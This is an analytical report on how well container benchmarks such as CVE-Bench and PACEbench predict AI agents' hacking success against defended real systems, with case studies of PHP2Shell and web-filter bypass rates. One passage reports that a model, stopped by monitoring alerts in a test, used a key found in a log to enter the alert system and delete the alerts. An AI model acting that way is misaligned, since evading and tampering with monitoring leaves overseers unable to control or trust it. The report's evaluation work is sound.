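The records are also incomplete, because they include only breaches that someone noticed and reported to an investigator, an insurer or the police. Ransomware was present in 48 per cent of the breaches, and victims notice it because the attackers demand payment. They are much more likely to miss a spy who copies a database and leaves. Verizon also acknowledges that its analysts often lack specific details because of the secrecy around these cases.

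Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities recorded in the CVE catalogue, according to VulnCheck figures that Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). With more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, that comes to about 1,400 exploited flaws. This figure is a minimum, since a flaw counts only after someone has caught an attacker using it.

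Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench without considering whether attackers were using them. At the average rate of 1.4 per cent, attackers would be exploiting fewer than one of the 40, though critical flaws in web applications surely attract more than the average. Attackers have limited time and pick the most profitable flaws, so the lack of attacks on the other 98.6 per cent does not show that deployed instances are well protected. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers have had little need for new flaws because flaws that are years old still supply enough victims. He also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job. If agents make it easy to write exploits for the neglected flaws, the 1.4 per cent could rise even if organisations' defences stay the same. So far the rate has stayed about level while the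 total number of flaws doubled, which means the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, tested the defences of much of the web. PHP runs some 70 per cent of websites, and the flaws let an attacker without an account run commands on the server. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, they had been in the code for more than a decade. Researchers had found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, but these were left unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* credits the discovery of PHP2Shell to Calif, a security research company, together with OpenAI and Wiz. Whittaker writes that Calif used AI in developing working exploits.

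The PHP Foundation spent months getting fixes for flaws in PHP to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October, but technical details leaked before that date. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October. Government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. Many operators had no official patch to install. The flaws go back to version 5.4, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and none for 8.1 or older.

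Attack traffic grew quickly, and by the morning of 26 October the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Most of this traffic shows only that attackers tried to break in. For example, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes two days of attempts against decoy servers that imitate PHP, where no exploit could have succeeded.

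Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, set up decoys running real, unpatched PHP. He recorded 35 successful break-ins and traced each one from the incoming request to the command prompt it opened. He deliberately made the attack easy by running only one worker process, whereas a busy web server divides requests among several. Both flaws corrupt memory, and with one worker the attacker can presumably better predict what that memory contains.

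SC Media UK found no public report of a successful attack outside the decoys as of the afternoon of 26 October. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it withdrew the statement two days later. Some victims may not have disclosed attacks.

Karimi's decoy was in effect a target container. The exploits worked there, but there was no wave of break-ins that same week, even though most of the web depends on the language involved. On its face, this is strong evidence that success against a container overstates the danger to deployed instances.

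It is weaker than it looks because several things happened at once. The early fixes reduced *N* at the hosts with the most sites, and some operators took their sites down. Also, *p*, the chance of success against each copy, was low because most attackers had no working exploit, which has little to do with anyone's defences. On 26 October Sanabria judged all the publicly available exploits to be non-functional.

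Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, described a better exploit that his company has not released. He said it works against ordinary production settings, with address randomisation on, several workers, normal memory limits and other traffic, and gives the attacker full control of the machine. SC Media UK had this second-hand, from an executive at another company, who added "if that holds up". If it does, standard PHP servers were never much harder to break into than Karimi's decoy for someone with enough skill. The scarcity of that skill protected their owners, and an agent able to write the same exploit would quickly remove that protection.

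VulnCheck's quick rule would have classed both flaws as not automatable because they corrupt memory. That classification was about right for the attackers of that October week, but it would be badly wrong for the Trail of Bits exploit.

Attackers had working exploits for cPanel and for the 2024 PHP flaw, and hundreds or thousands of break-ins followed in each case. Attackers do compromise many deployed instances when an exploit is easy to use, even if the total is far below what a version scan would suggest.

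Whittaker warned on 30 October that millions of websites and servers remained unpatched against PHP2Shell. On 23 November a further flaw reopened the attack path, as Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. If something interrupts PHP while it overwrites a visitor's session data, an attacker who controls the new data may be able to run code. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published on 3 December, Irei (2026) was still discussing whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

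### The range of deployed instances

The worst-defended systems are devices that nobody maintains. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs the administration pages of 12-year-old home routers, storage boxes and company appliances. He considers them a low risk as long as strangers can't reach them. A device on the open internet that still has its factory password and hasn't been patched since purchase is an easier target than anything in CVE-Bench.

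Small self-managed websites come next, and there are a great many of them. Suppose that WordPress sites use proxy services as often as other sites do, so that 71.5 per cent have no known one. Censys found that 86 per cent were not on the latest WordPress patch. The two groups have to overlap by at least

71.5 + 86 − 100 = 57.5 per cent,

so on this assumption more than half of WordPress sites would have neither a known proxy service in front nor a current version behind it. That doesn't make each of them vulnerable to a given bug, and some will have a filter that W3Techs can't see. But for a bug that they do have, many of these sites are probably close to the Tutor LMS container, with the addition of old plugins and human passwords.

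If the college rents space from one of the largest hosts, its WordPress site may have received the PHP fix before the public knew of the flaw, without the college doing anything. The same site on a server under a lecturer's desk would have stayed unpatched until the lecturer installed the fix.

Many companies defend their public-facing systems well but their internal networks poorly. Sanabria thinks most of the firms that attackers target and compromise run Microsoft systems on flat networks, where any machine can connect to almost any other. A WAF on the public website does not protect such a company once an intruder is inside, and the intruder may have got in without touching the website.

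The best-defended organisations have every layer of defence: a tuned filter, a separate login, restricted accounts, and staff who read the alerts and can take a site offline within the hour. Their systems are the least like a target container. Even they have to find every copy of a flaw before they can fix it. The 13,000 organisations in Verizon's patching data, many of which can afford good security teams, took a median of 43 days to find and fix every copy of a flaw that criminals were already using.

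## Why a container score could err in either direction

The defences around a deployed instance lower an agent's chance of success, while the instance's extra weaknesses raise it. A small formula shows when one effect outweighs the other.

### A model of the gap

Let *p* now stand for the agent's chance of success on the container, and *q* for its chance against one deployed instance. The survival rate, *s*, is the share of container successes that would still work with the deployed instance's defences in place. Finally, *r* is the chance that the tested route fails but the agent gets in by a route the container lacks. Then

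*q* = *ps* + *r*.

The container overstates the agent's chances when *q* is less than *p*, which happens when

*r* < *p*(1 − *s*).

Deployed software may have added defences that block attacks that work in the container, and extra openings that let other attacks succeed. The container score overstates how often attacks would succeed against the deployed software if the defences block more attacks than the extra openings allow.

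Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent breaks into a container 60 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of these successes would still work against the defences of a well-run payroll system, and other routes add 5 percentage points, then *q* = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.23. The container score is more than two and a half times the true figure. In a second invented example, the agent breaks into a different container only 10 per cent of the time. The deployed copy is a neglected website where 80 per cent of successes would still work, and old plugins and weak passwords add 15 points. Then *q* = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.23, and the container score is less than half the true figure. The agent is equally likely to break into either deployed system, although its container scores were 60 and 10 per cent.

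If the owner has already patched the bug, *s* is zero and only *r* remains. Otherwise *s* depends on both the bug and the defences. For the Tutor LMS flaw, *s* is close to one behind a general-purpose filter and close to zero behind a rule written for that CVE. Survival rates for separate defences can be multiplied only if the defences work independently. Two filters that each let through half of all exploits will together let through a quarter if they are independent, but half if they use the same rules. *s* is also higher for an agent that notices a block and rewrites its exploit than for one that uses a fixed exploit.

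The success rate on deployed instances must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so a container score of *p* per cent can overstate it by at most *p* points and understate it by at most 100 − *p*. GPT-4o agents scored 13 per cent on CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting, which could have been up to 87 points too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports 90 per cent for a newer model in the same setting. That score can be at most 10 points too low, but it could be up to 90 points too high.

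Evaluators rarely measure *s* or *r*, so nobody can yet convert one kind of score into the other. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several kinds of security test, calls for studies that compare benchmark results with real professional outcomes. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, treats existing measures as separate sources of evidence and declines to estimate the probability of real incidents from them.

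### Many targets at once

An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation to break into can manage with a very small *q*. If the attacker tries *N* instances and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

With *q* = 0.02 and *N* = 200, an agent that fails 49 times out of 50 has about a 98 per cent chance of getting into at least one instance, and it gets into four on average. Attempts in the original CVE-Bench experiments cost under $2 each on average, so 200 attempts at that rate would cost less than $400. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, gives this kind of scale as a reason to worry about full automation. Human operators limit how many attacks a group can run, whereas autonomous systems could attack many targets at once.

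Independence is a strong assumption, though. Copies of the same program often share a version and a configuration, so an exploit that fails on one copy because of a default setting will fail on every copy with that setting. The next table uses the same invented figures of 2 per cent and 200 instances, under the assumption that an attack has the same result on every copy within a group.

| How the 200 instances are set up | Chance of at least one break-in | Average number of break-ins |
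|---|---|---|
| All different | 98% | 4 |
| Ten groups of 20 identical copies | 18% | 4 |
| One group of 200 identical copies | 2% | 4 |

The average number of compromised copies stays the same, but the distribution of harm changes. If all the copies respond to the exploit in the same way, the attacker usually compromises none and, one time in fifty, compromises all 200. Most real software falls between this case and one where the exploit has an independent chance on each copy. For example, an exploit that has to guess a memory address has a new chance on each copy, even when the copies are identical.

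Defenders' decisions also link the security of different instances. When the few largest web hosts installed the PHP2Shell fixes early, they protected a great many sites at once. The 98 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for thousands of sites that one host manages centrally, though it is a fair warning about a mixed collection of badly maintained systems.

### The case that containers overstate

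*PACEbench* and *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), which both built more demanding tests, argue most directly that simple targets make agents look more capable than they are. AI developers also accept much of this argument.

*PACEbench* objects that existing tests make a "presumption of guilt", because the agent attacks a host that the evaluator knows to be vulnerable. The objection is to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string, but it applies equally to containers built from CVEs. Mamun and colleagues extend it to simulated networks, where designers also make sure there are plenty of flaws to find. However, a real attacker can scan for vulnerable versions before choosing a target, and mistakes in the scan lead only to wasted attempts.

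Some agents no longer need a known flaw either. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, gives agents current software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 such tasks. This weakens the objection for the best agents, though even that model failed most of the tasks.

The absence of filters and defenders is harder to dismiss. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) criticises most security benchmarks for being static datasets with no environment that responds to the attacker. OpenAI also acknowledges that its own simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring that might disrupt an attack. But many deployed instances have no filter and nobody monitoring them, and for those *s* is close to one.

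Monitoring can also have flaws. In one OpenAI scenario that did include detection rules, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by accident, and the model failed the scenario once the company removed this opening. Real administrators also leave keys in logs, so the mistake was fairly realistic.

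A failed attempt in a container also only loses the agent time, whereas on a monitored system it may reveal the attacker. OpenAI tries to account for this by giving each model three attempts at a CVE-Bench task and reporting the average success rate, not whether any attempt worked. It reasons that an attacker who succeeds consistently is more likely to avoid systems that look for repeated attempts. Detection matters more to a spy who wants one ministry's files and may get no second chance than to a criminal with rented IP addresses, who loses little when one shop blocks one of them. The criminal loses more if the attack uses a secret exploit, because a defender who records it can help everyone else block it.

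Finally, a working exploit is only one part of an intrusion. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* found that models performed strongly on knowledge questions and basic challenges but had serious weaknesses when they had to carry out attacks in several steps. Mamun and colleagues cite it as evidence that success on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a complete attack.

The gap can exist even within a single machine. One exploit that Irregular describes ran the agent's code inside a browser's JavaScript engine, which executes the programs in web pages. The browser's content sandbox, which confines those programs, was switched off for the test, so an attacker facing an ordinary browser would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

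Not every attacker needs a complete intrusion. Deleting the college's course records, for example, takes one request. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it and read its data, which is most of what a data thief wants. But sensible owners keep databases off the open internet, so the thief might need another way in before using the flaw. The objection is therefore much stronger when a score represents the takeover of a company than when it represents damage to one exposed program.

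### The case that containers understate

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consulting firm and government contractor Booz Allen, argues that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reaches a similar view by a different argument. Leading models scored around 50 per cent or below on benchmarks such as CVE-Bench, yet attackers were already using AI frequently and successfully, so the paper infers that the benchmarks miss important features of production systems.

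That inference is rather weak. Attackers may use AI for easy tasks or give it a lot of help, and reports of successful attacks don't show how many failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that incident reports are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. The low scores soon went out of date too, since OpenAI reported its 90 per cent on CVE-Bench two months later. The more specific arguments about time, tools, human help and routes deserve more weight.

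The original CVE-Bench runs stopped after 30 rounds, but a determined attacker would keep going. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that performance kept improving as the model was allowed to read and write more text. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI linked longer autonomous runs to brute-force attacks. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a summary of the same article, includes this reply: "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". Extra time raises *p* but lowers *s* if the agent uses it for noisy guessing.

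Newer tests have also relaxed the limits. Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted it when it gave up. Restarting may not add much for the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test with 16 graded steps towards a full exploit of a browser engine. The model completed 11.80 steps on average when left alone, and 12.61 when a program told it to keep trying each time it stopped early. Both versions had a limit of 300 turns.

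Booz Allen's argument centres on tools. An attack harness is software that gives a model tools, memory and feedback. In the firm's tests, a weaker model with a good harness rivalled the strongest one. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access in some simulated-network tests so agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. This made the tests more realistic but harder to contain, and OpenAI later disclosed them among its security incidents.

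An evaluator can answer the objection about tools by testing a model with the best available harness, though attackers may build a better one later. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it has an interest in a large estimate of the threat, but its report also states that real-world offensive capability still trails benchmark performance. The two claims are compatible if a bare model performs worse than a well-equipped agent on any target, and both perform worse on real targets than on artificial ones.

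Evaluators usually leave the agent to work alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a test may then record a failure at an obstacle that a person could easily clear. Mamun and colleagues found that agents following an expert's plan completed more tasks than agents that planned their own attacks, but still failed often. Relying on human help also limits the number of attacks. If a person needs half an hour to rescue each stuck attack, that person can rescue only 16 in an eight-hour day. Human help therefore increases the danger to one chosen organisation more than the danger to thousands of small websites.

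CVE-Bench also sets *r* to zero, or nearly so, by forbidding attacks on other ports and systems. But some of the extra routes on a deployed instance are dead ends. OpenAI notes that its simulated networks contain fewer distracting details than a network in use for years, which makes the best attack path easier to find. An agent on a real network may waste time on an old server that leads nowhere and never try the exploit that would have worked. The extra routes would then raise *r* but lower *s*, so the net effect could go either way.

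Attackers can also choose the weakest of many targets, which evaluators can't reproduce with a single container. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 196 of 200 companies are impossible to break into and four still use a factory password. The average *q* is 2 per cent, but an attacker who tries every company is certain to get into four. This doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular company, unless it is one of the four. The argument is therefore strong for the total number of victims but has little bearing on well-defended organisations, which several AI developers name in their risk thresholds.

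### How developers use the scores

Large AI developers publish frameworks that name the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum collected six developers' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. These thresholds differ in how well protected the target has to be.

| Developer | What the threshold specifies about the target |
|---|---|
| Meta | A company-sized network that follows best practice, for example fully patched and with multifactor authentication; or popular software that follows security best practice |
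| OpenAI, "High" | "Reasonably hardened" targets; or any operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Many hardened, critical real-world systems; or hardened targets |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Major vulnerabilities, for a low-skilled attacker; or hardened targets, for an expert one |
| Amazon | New, high-value vulnerabilities; no level of protection |
| Anthropic | Sophisticated destructive attacks; no level of protection |
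| Google DeepMind | High-impact attacks at severe scale; no level of protection |

For a hardened target, both *s* and *r* should be small, so a container score will usually be too high. If the threshold concerns damage at scale, badly protected systems also count, and a low container score is less reassuring. The Forum advises developers to base each decision on several kinds of evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle it. It also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which combination of results is enough, or how test performance translates into risk.

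OpenAI used CVE-Bench in such a decision in February 2026. A model reaches the company's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by either of the two routes in the table. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, on CVE-Bench and in simulated networks. It considered excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, since a model could achieve them and still be unable to carry out large-scale attacks on hardened targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule this out and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

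CVE-Bench contributed less to the decision than its 90 per cent score might suggest. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks three times each, for 102 runs. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 87 per cent, or about three fewer successful runs, and OpenAI had decided that it did not reach High. The two models differed much more on the simulated networks, where the share of scenarios solved at least once rose from 53 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, which predates the grading corrections in version 2.0, so some of the successes may not have been real break-ins.

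The limitation OpenAI lists for CVE-Bench is that it covers only web applications, whose flaws the company considers less important than those in operating systems. OpenAI criticises the lack of defenders only in its simulated networks, although the CVE-Bench containers have none either.

Treating a high score as necessary is also risky, because it assumes that an agent that fails in the containers won't succeed by other means. This is reasonable for hardened targets, where *r* is small. But an agent that is poor at web exploits could be very good at trying stolen passwords on thousands of companies. It would fail CVE-Bench but could still help an attacker scale up.

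Anthropic relies less on any one score. Its compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but needs people to complete large operations, while a Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself and develops new offensive capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though approaching Tier 2. By then, the model had written working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts. That test ran in a container without the browser's process sandbox and several other protections.

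In another Anthropic test, the model had to find flaws itself in fully patched open-source programs. It gained the highest level of control on 17 targets, from a set of about 830 starting points. The two tests use different software and tasks, so the drop from 98 to about 2 per cent doesn't measure *s*, but it does show how little a score near 100 per cent reveals about harder conditions. Anthropic still judged the results strong enough to block potentially harmful cyber uses in the public version of the model, and accepted that this would also block some harmless work, which is the downside of treating a score as more serious than it may be. If a developer instead underestimates the risk, attackers may get a capable tool with too few restrictions.

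By September, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench because its models' scores were too close to the maximum to be useful. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold, so its experts tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the model broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release. It succeeded, but the extra protections delayed it by 12 hours. Without this second test, nobody would have known whether the missing protections mattered.

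The system card also describes its evaluation results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because the model might do better with better tools or longer runs. This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier warnings about undefended targets. For a model that scores 90 per cent, such help might raise *p*, but *q* could still be far below 90 per cent if defences stop most of its exploits.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular agreed that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two organisations tested different systems and may have meant different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum had pointed out in February that developers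 had little agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

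## Tests with a firewall, proxy or login in front of the target

An evaluator could measure how often exploits get past a filter by running the same agent against the same container with and without the filter. Hardly anyone has published this comparison. Most of the evidence comes from filter tests that use ready-made attacks and from one small benchmark. A wave of attacks in December 2025 adds some evidence from live systems.

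### How a filter decides

Each rule in OWASP's Core Rule Set describes a suspicious feature, such as database commands in a form field, and adds points to any request that matches it, with more points for more serious features. By default, a critical match adds five points and a warning adds three. The WAF blocks any request that reaches five, so one critical match or two warnings are enough. If the WAF is blocking customers, an operator can raise the threshold, switch off particular rules or stay at paranoia level 1, where fewer rules apply.

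At that default level, the filter misses a fair number of attacks, even unsophisticated ones. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) used the scanner Burp to send 901 SQL injection inputs to a deliberately vulnerable website behind ModSecurity, an open-source WAF, running the Core Rule Set at level 1. ModSecurity missed 109 of them, or 12 per cent. Some of those 109 may have been probes that would not have extracted any data, so 12 per cent is not the rate at which working exploits get past the filter.

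Operators accept such misses because almost all of their traffic is legitimate. In an invented example, a shop receives a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. A lenient setting blocks 88 of the attacks and about 1,000 legitimate requests, or one in 1,000. A strict setting blocks 97 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests, or one in 100. Few shops would turn away 9,000 more legitimate requests a day to stop nine more attacks.

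A single summary score can hide how many legitimate requests a filter blocks. The *WAF Comparison Project*, a testing tool from the WAF vendor openappsec, rates filters by "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of attacks blocked and the share of legitimate requests allowed. The invented shop's lenient setting would score about 94 per cent and its strict setting 98 per cent, even though the strict setting would lose the shop more customers. *WAPP* (2026) reports blocked attacks and false alarms separately, which is more useful to an operator.

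*WAPP* also tests a filter that learns from live traffic what normal requests look like and blocks those that don't fit, instead of looking for known signs of attack. This can stop attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but it has the same trade-off, since it may also block a customer with an unusual name or a long address.

Neither kind of filter helps much against a missing permission check like the one in Tutor LMS. Yang and Hu (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, describe attacks on permissions and business rules as requests that are valid in form but violate rules about ownership, role or workflow. To block such a request to Tutor LMS, the WAF would need information about who is allowed to delete courses.

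### Blocked routes and required logins

A reverse proxy can stop an attack without detecting it. An administrator can configure the proxy to refuse outside requests for certain pages, so that outsiders can't reach flaws in those pages through it. The proxy may also change requests, for example by dropping headers, rewriting addresses or limiting length, so an exploit that depends on the exact form of a request may work against the bare container and fail behind the proxy. The proxy can also replace the application's detailed error messages with a generic page, which leaves the agent with less information for its next attempt.

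Yang and Hu measured how much protection a restricted interface gives. They first confirmed that 44 flaws in twelve families of web applications, some from CVE-Bench, were each exploitable through the application's ordinary interface. They then put a narrower interface in front of the vulnerable software, offering only the operations that legitimate users need. Its designers never saw the vulnerability reports, so they could not tailor it to the flaws. The attacker had to send every request through this interface, first with a script and then by instructing a commercial AI agent.

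With the main design, 40 of the 44 flaws remained exploitable. Across all the designs tested, the exploitable share ranged from 39 to 95 per cent. Swapping one AI agent for another changed the result by at most 4.5 percentage points, or two flaws. The failed attacks needed an operation that the interface did not offer or more control over an input than it allowed. Yang and Hu also tested 50 legitimate tasks and found that some of the restrictive designs prevented ordinary work.

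These percentages are real survival rates, measured on the same software with and without a restriction, but they apply to interfaces built for AI assistants. An administrator who knows about a flaw can also block the affected route. The agents were carrying out attacks that someone else had designed, so the experiment shows little about how well an agent could find its own way around a restriction.

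If the flaw lies behind a login, the survival rate is roughly the chance that the attacker gets a suitable account multiplied by the chance that the exploit works from that account. Suppose an exploit works 90 per cent of the time for anyone with an account. The attacker's chance of success is close to 90 per cent on a course site with open registration, but 9 per cent on a payroll system where the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a password.

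Some tests give the agent a working login. In *VAST* (2026), the agent starts with the name and password of a low-privilege account and must find a flaw that lets it perform a privileged operation. Its instructions are to read error messages closely, because the message for a rejected request may include the name of the missing header or token. A careful operator would try not to give outsiders that much detail. The test is a reasonable model of a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password, but it doesn't measure how often an outsider would get past the login. No published test appears to run the same agents against the same flaws with and without an account.

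### PACEbench

*PACEbench* is the best-known attempt to test agents against firewalls. Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions released it in October 2025. It has 32 tasks in four groups. An agent succeeds by finding a flag, a random string that the evaluators place in the database or file system of each vulnerable machine. Each model had five attempts per task, and the best one counted. Attempts were limited to 80 steps on tasks with a single target and 150 steps on all other tasks.

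The first group has 17 single CVEs, much like other target containers. Most have a pass rate from a Chinese training platform, where 30 to 87 per cent of human players solved them. The second group has seven tasks with several services side by side, and the third has five chains in which the agent has to break into one machine to reach the next. The last group has three tasks in which the agent can reach a vulnerable web application only through a web application firewall (WAF). One uses ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set, one uses Naxsi, which blocks traffic that departs from learned normal behaviour, and one uses Coraza, a newer engine that can run the same rules as ModSecurity.

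The table gives scores from a summary of the *PACEbench* version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. This version adds GPT-5 to the original seven models.

| Model | Single CVE | Several services | Chains | Behind a WAF | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.241 |
| GPT-5 | 0.412 | 0.263 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.181 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.353 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.154 |
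| o4-mini | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.118 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The October 2025 version had an error in the row for GPT-5-mini. It printed 0.263 for several services, 0.316 for chains and 0.185 for the total. With the benchmark's weights (0.2 for the first and last groups, 0.3 for the middle two), those subscores give

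0.2 × 0.353 + 0.3 × 0.263 + 0.3 × 0.316 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.244,

which would have put GPT-5-mini slightly ahead of Claude. The corrected row adds up. The firewall column is the same in both versions.

The scores are less precise than they look because they come from small counts. Claude solved 7 of the 17 single CVEs, and its other scores match 5 of 19 flags in the tests with several services and 4 of 15 in the chains.

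*PACEbench* attributes the drop from 0.412 to 0.263 largely to harmless machines that distracted the agents. The appendix doesn't support this well, since only two of the seven tasks include any harmless services (up-to-date copies of WordPress and the code-hosting program Gitea). The paper's example is a flaw that several models exploited on its own but none exploited in a mixed task. The appendix lists three vulnerable services in that task and no harmless ones. A tighter step budget could explain some of the drop, since an agent with 150 steps for three targets has 50 per target, compared with 80 for a single target. The mix of flaws also differs, because one CVE appears in three of the seven tasks and two others appear in two each.

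In one of the chains, a program has a flaw that normally lets an attacker skip the login and upload a malicious file. The evaluators repaired the part that skips the login, so the agent first had to steal a password from another server. Agents broke into that server but did not complete the chain. The later steps included moving to a hidden internal machine, so their failure can't be attributed to the login alone.

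### What the zeros behind the firewalls show

*PACEbench* concludes that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat", and treats the zero scores on targets behind firewalls as especially significant. There are several reasons to be more cautious.

The most serious problem is the lack of a baseline. The appendix describes the flaw behind the firewalls as simple and known, for instance an SQL injection, but doesn't identify it, so readers can't check whether the same models could exploit it without the firewall. Claude failed 10 of the 17 unprotected single-CVE tasks. If the evaluators had picked the flaw for a firewall task at random from those 17, Claude would have had a 59 per cent chance of failing even if the firewall did nothing. The flaw was probably easier to exploit than average, so the firewalls very likely did stop some attacks, but these results aren't enough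 to calculate *s*.

Three tasks are also too few for a score of zero to rule out a success rate above one half. If a model had probability *x* of solving each task, and the tasks were independent, it would fail all three with probability (1 − *x*)³, which is still 5 per cent when *x* is 0.63. The tasks are probably not independent, however, since Coraza and ModSecurity can share their rules.

The models tested in *PACEbench* were not the strongest available, even in October 2025. *PACEbench* used smaller versions of some models to save money, and dropped Claude 4 after a preliminary trial, partly because of its price. Some OpenAI models also occasionally refused to help with an attack, which counted as a failure. The agent software also affected the scores. When both ran Claude, the benchmark's own agent scored 0.18 higher on single CVEs than a rival agent, a difference of three tasks.

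*PACEbench* also overstates what an agent must do to get past a firewall. It states that the agent must discover a new bypass technique or an unknown flaw in the firewall, because the firewalls are up to date and have no publicly known vulnerabilities. But a firewall can miss an attack without having a flaw, as ModSecurity did with 109 of the scanner's inputs. *PACEbench* doesn't give the firewalls' sensitivity settings, so its firewalls may have been easier or harder to get past than a typical installation.

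Even so, the zeros are believable for those models. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) describes one system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write SQL injection payloads, the hostile part of a request. Only 0.06 per cent of them got past ModSecurity at level 1. Five attempts of 150 steps give an agent 750 steps. If Claude had tried a new payload at every step, and the same rate applied, the expected number getting through would have been 750 × 0.0006 = 0.45.

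### Newer tests of models against filters

No published test appears to have repeated the *PACEbench* comparison with 2026 models. Karakoc and Yilmaz come closest for filters. They ran about 2.2 million checks of model-written payloads against ten WAF set-ups and a test database. Their models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) are about as old as those in *PACEbench*. For some of the filters, the table shows the percentage of payloads that got through. The last two columns show the same GPT-4o system, first on its own and then with 11 attack strings from an earlier paper to work from.

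| Filter | Claude 3.7 system | GPT-4o system | GPT-4o system with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, level 1 | 0.06 | 5.70 | 50.19 |
| ModSecurity, level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coraza, level 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Coraza, level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudflare | 14.70 | 10.39 | 45.96 |
| AWS | 4.98 | 33.00 | 50.65 |

Good examples helped the attacker much more than the choice between these models, and an agent with internet access can look for examples itself. Moving ModSecurity up one level cut the rate from about half to zero. The defender's setting and the attacker's preparation can each completely change the result, so a result for "a WAF" in general means little.

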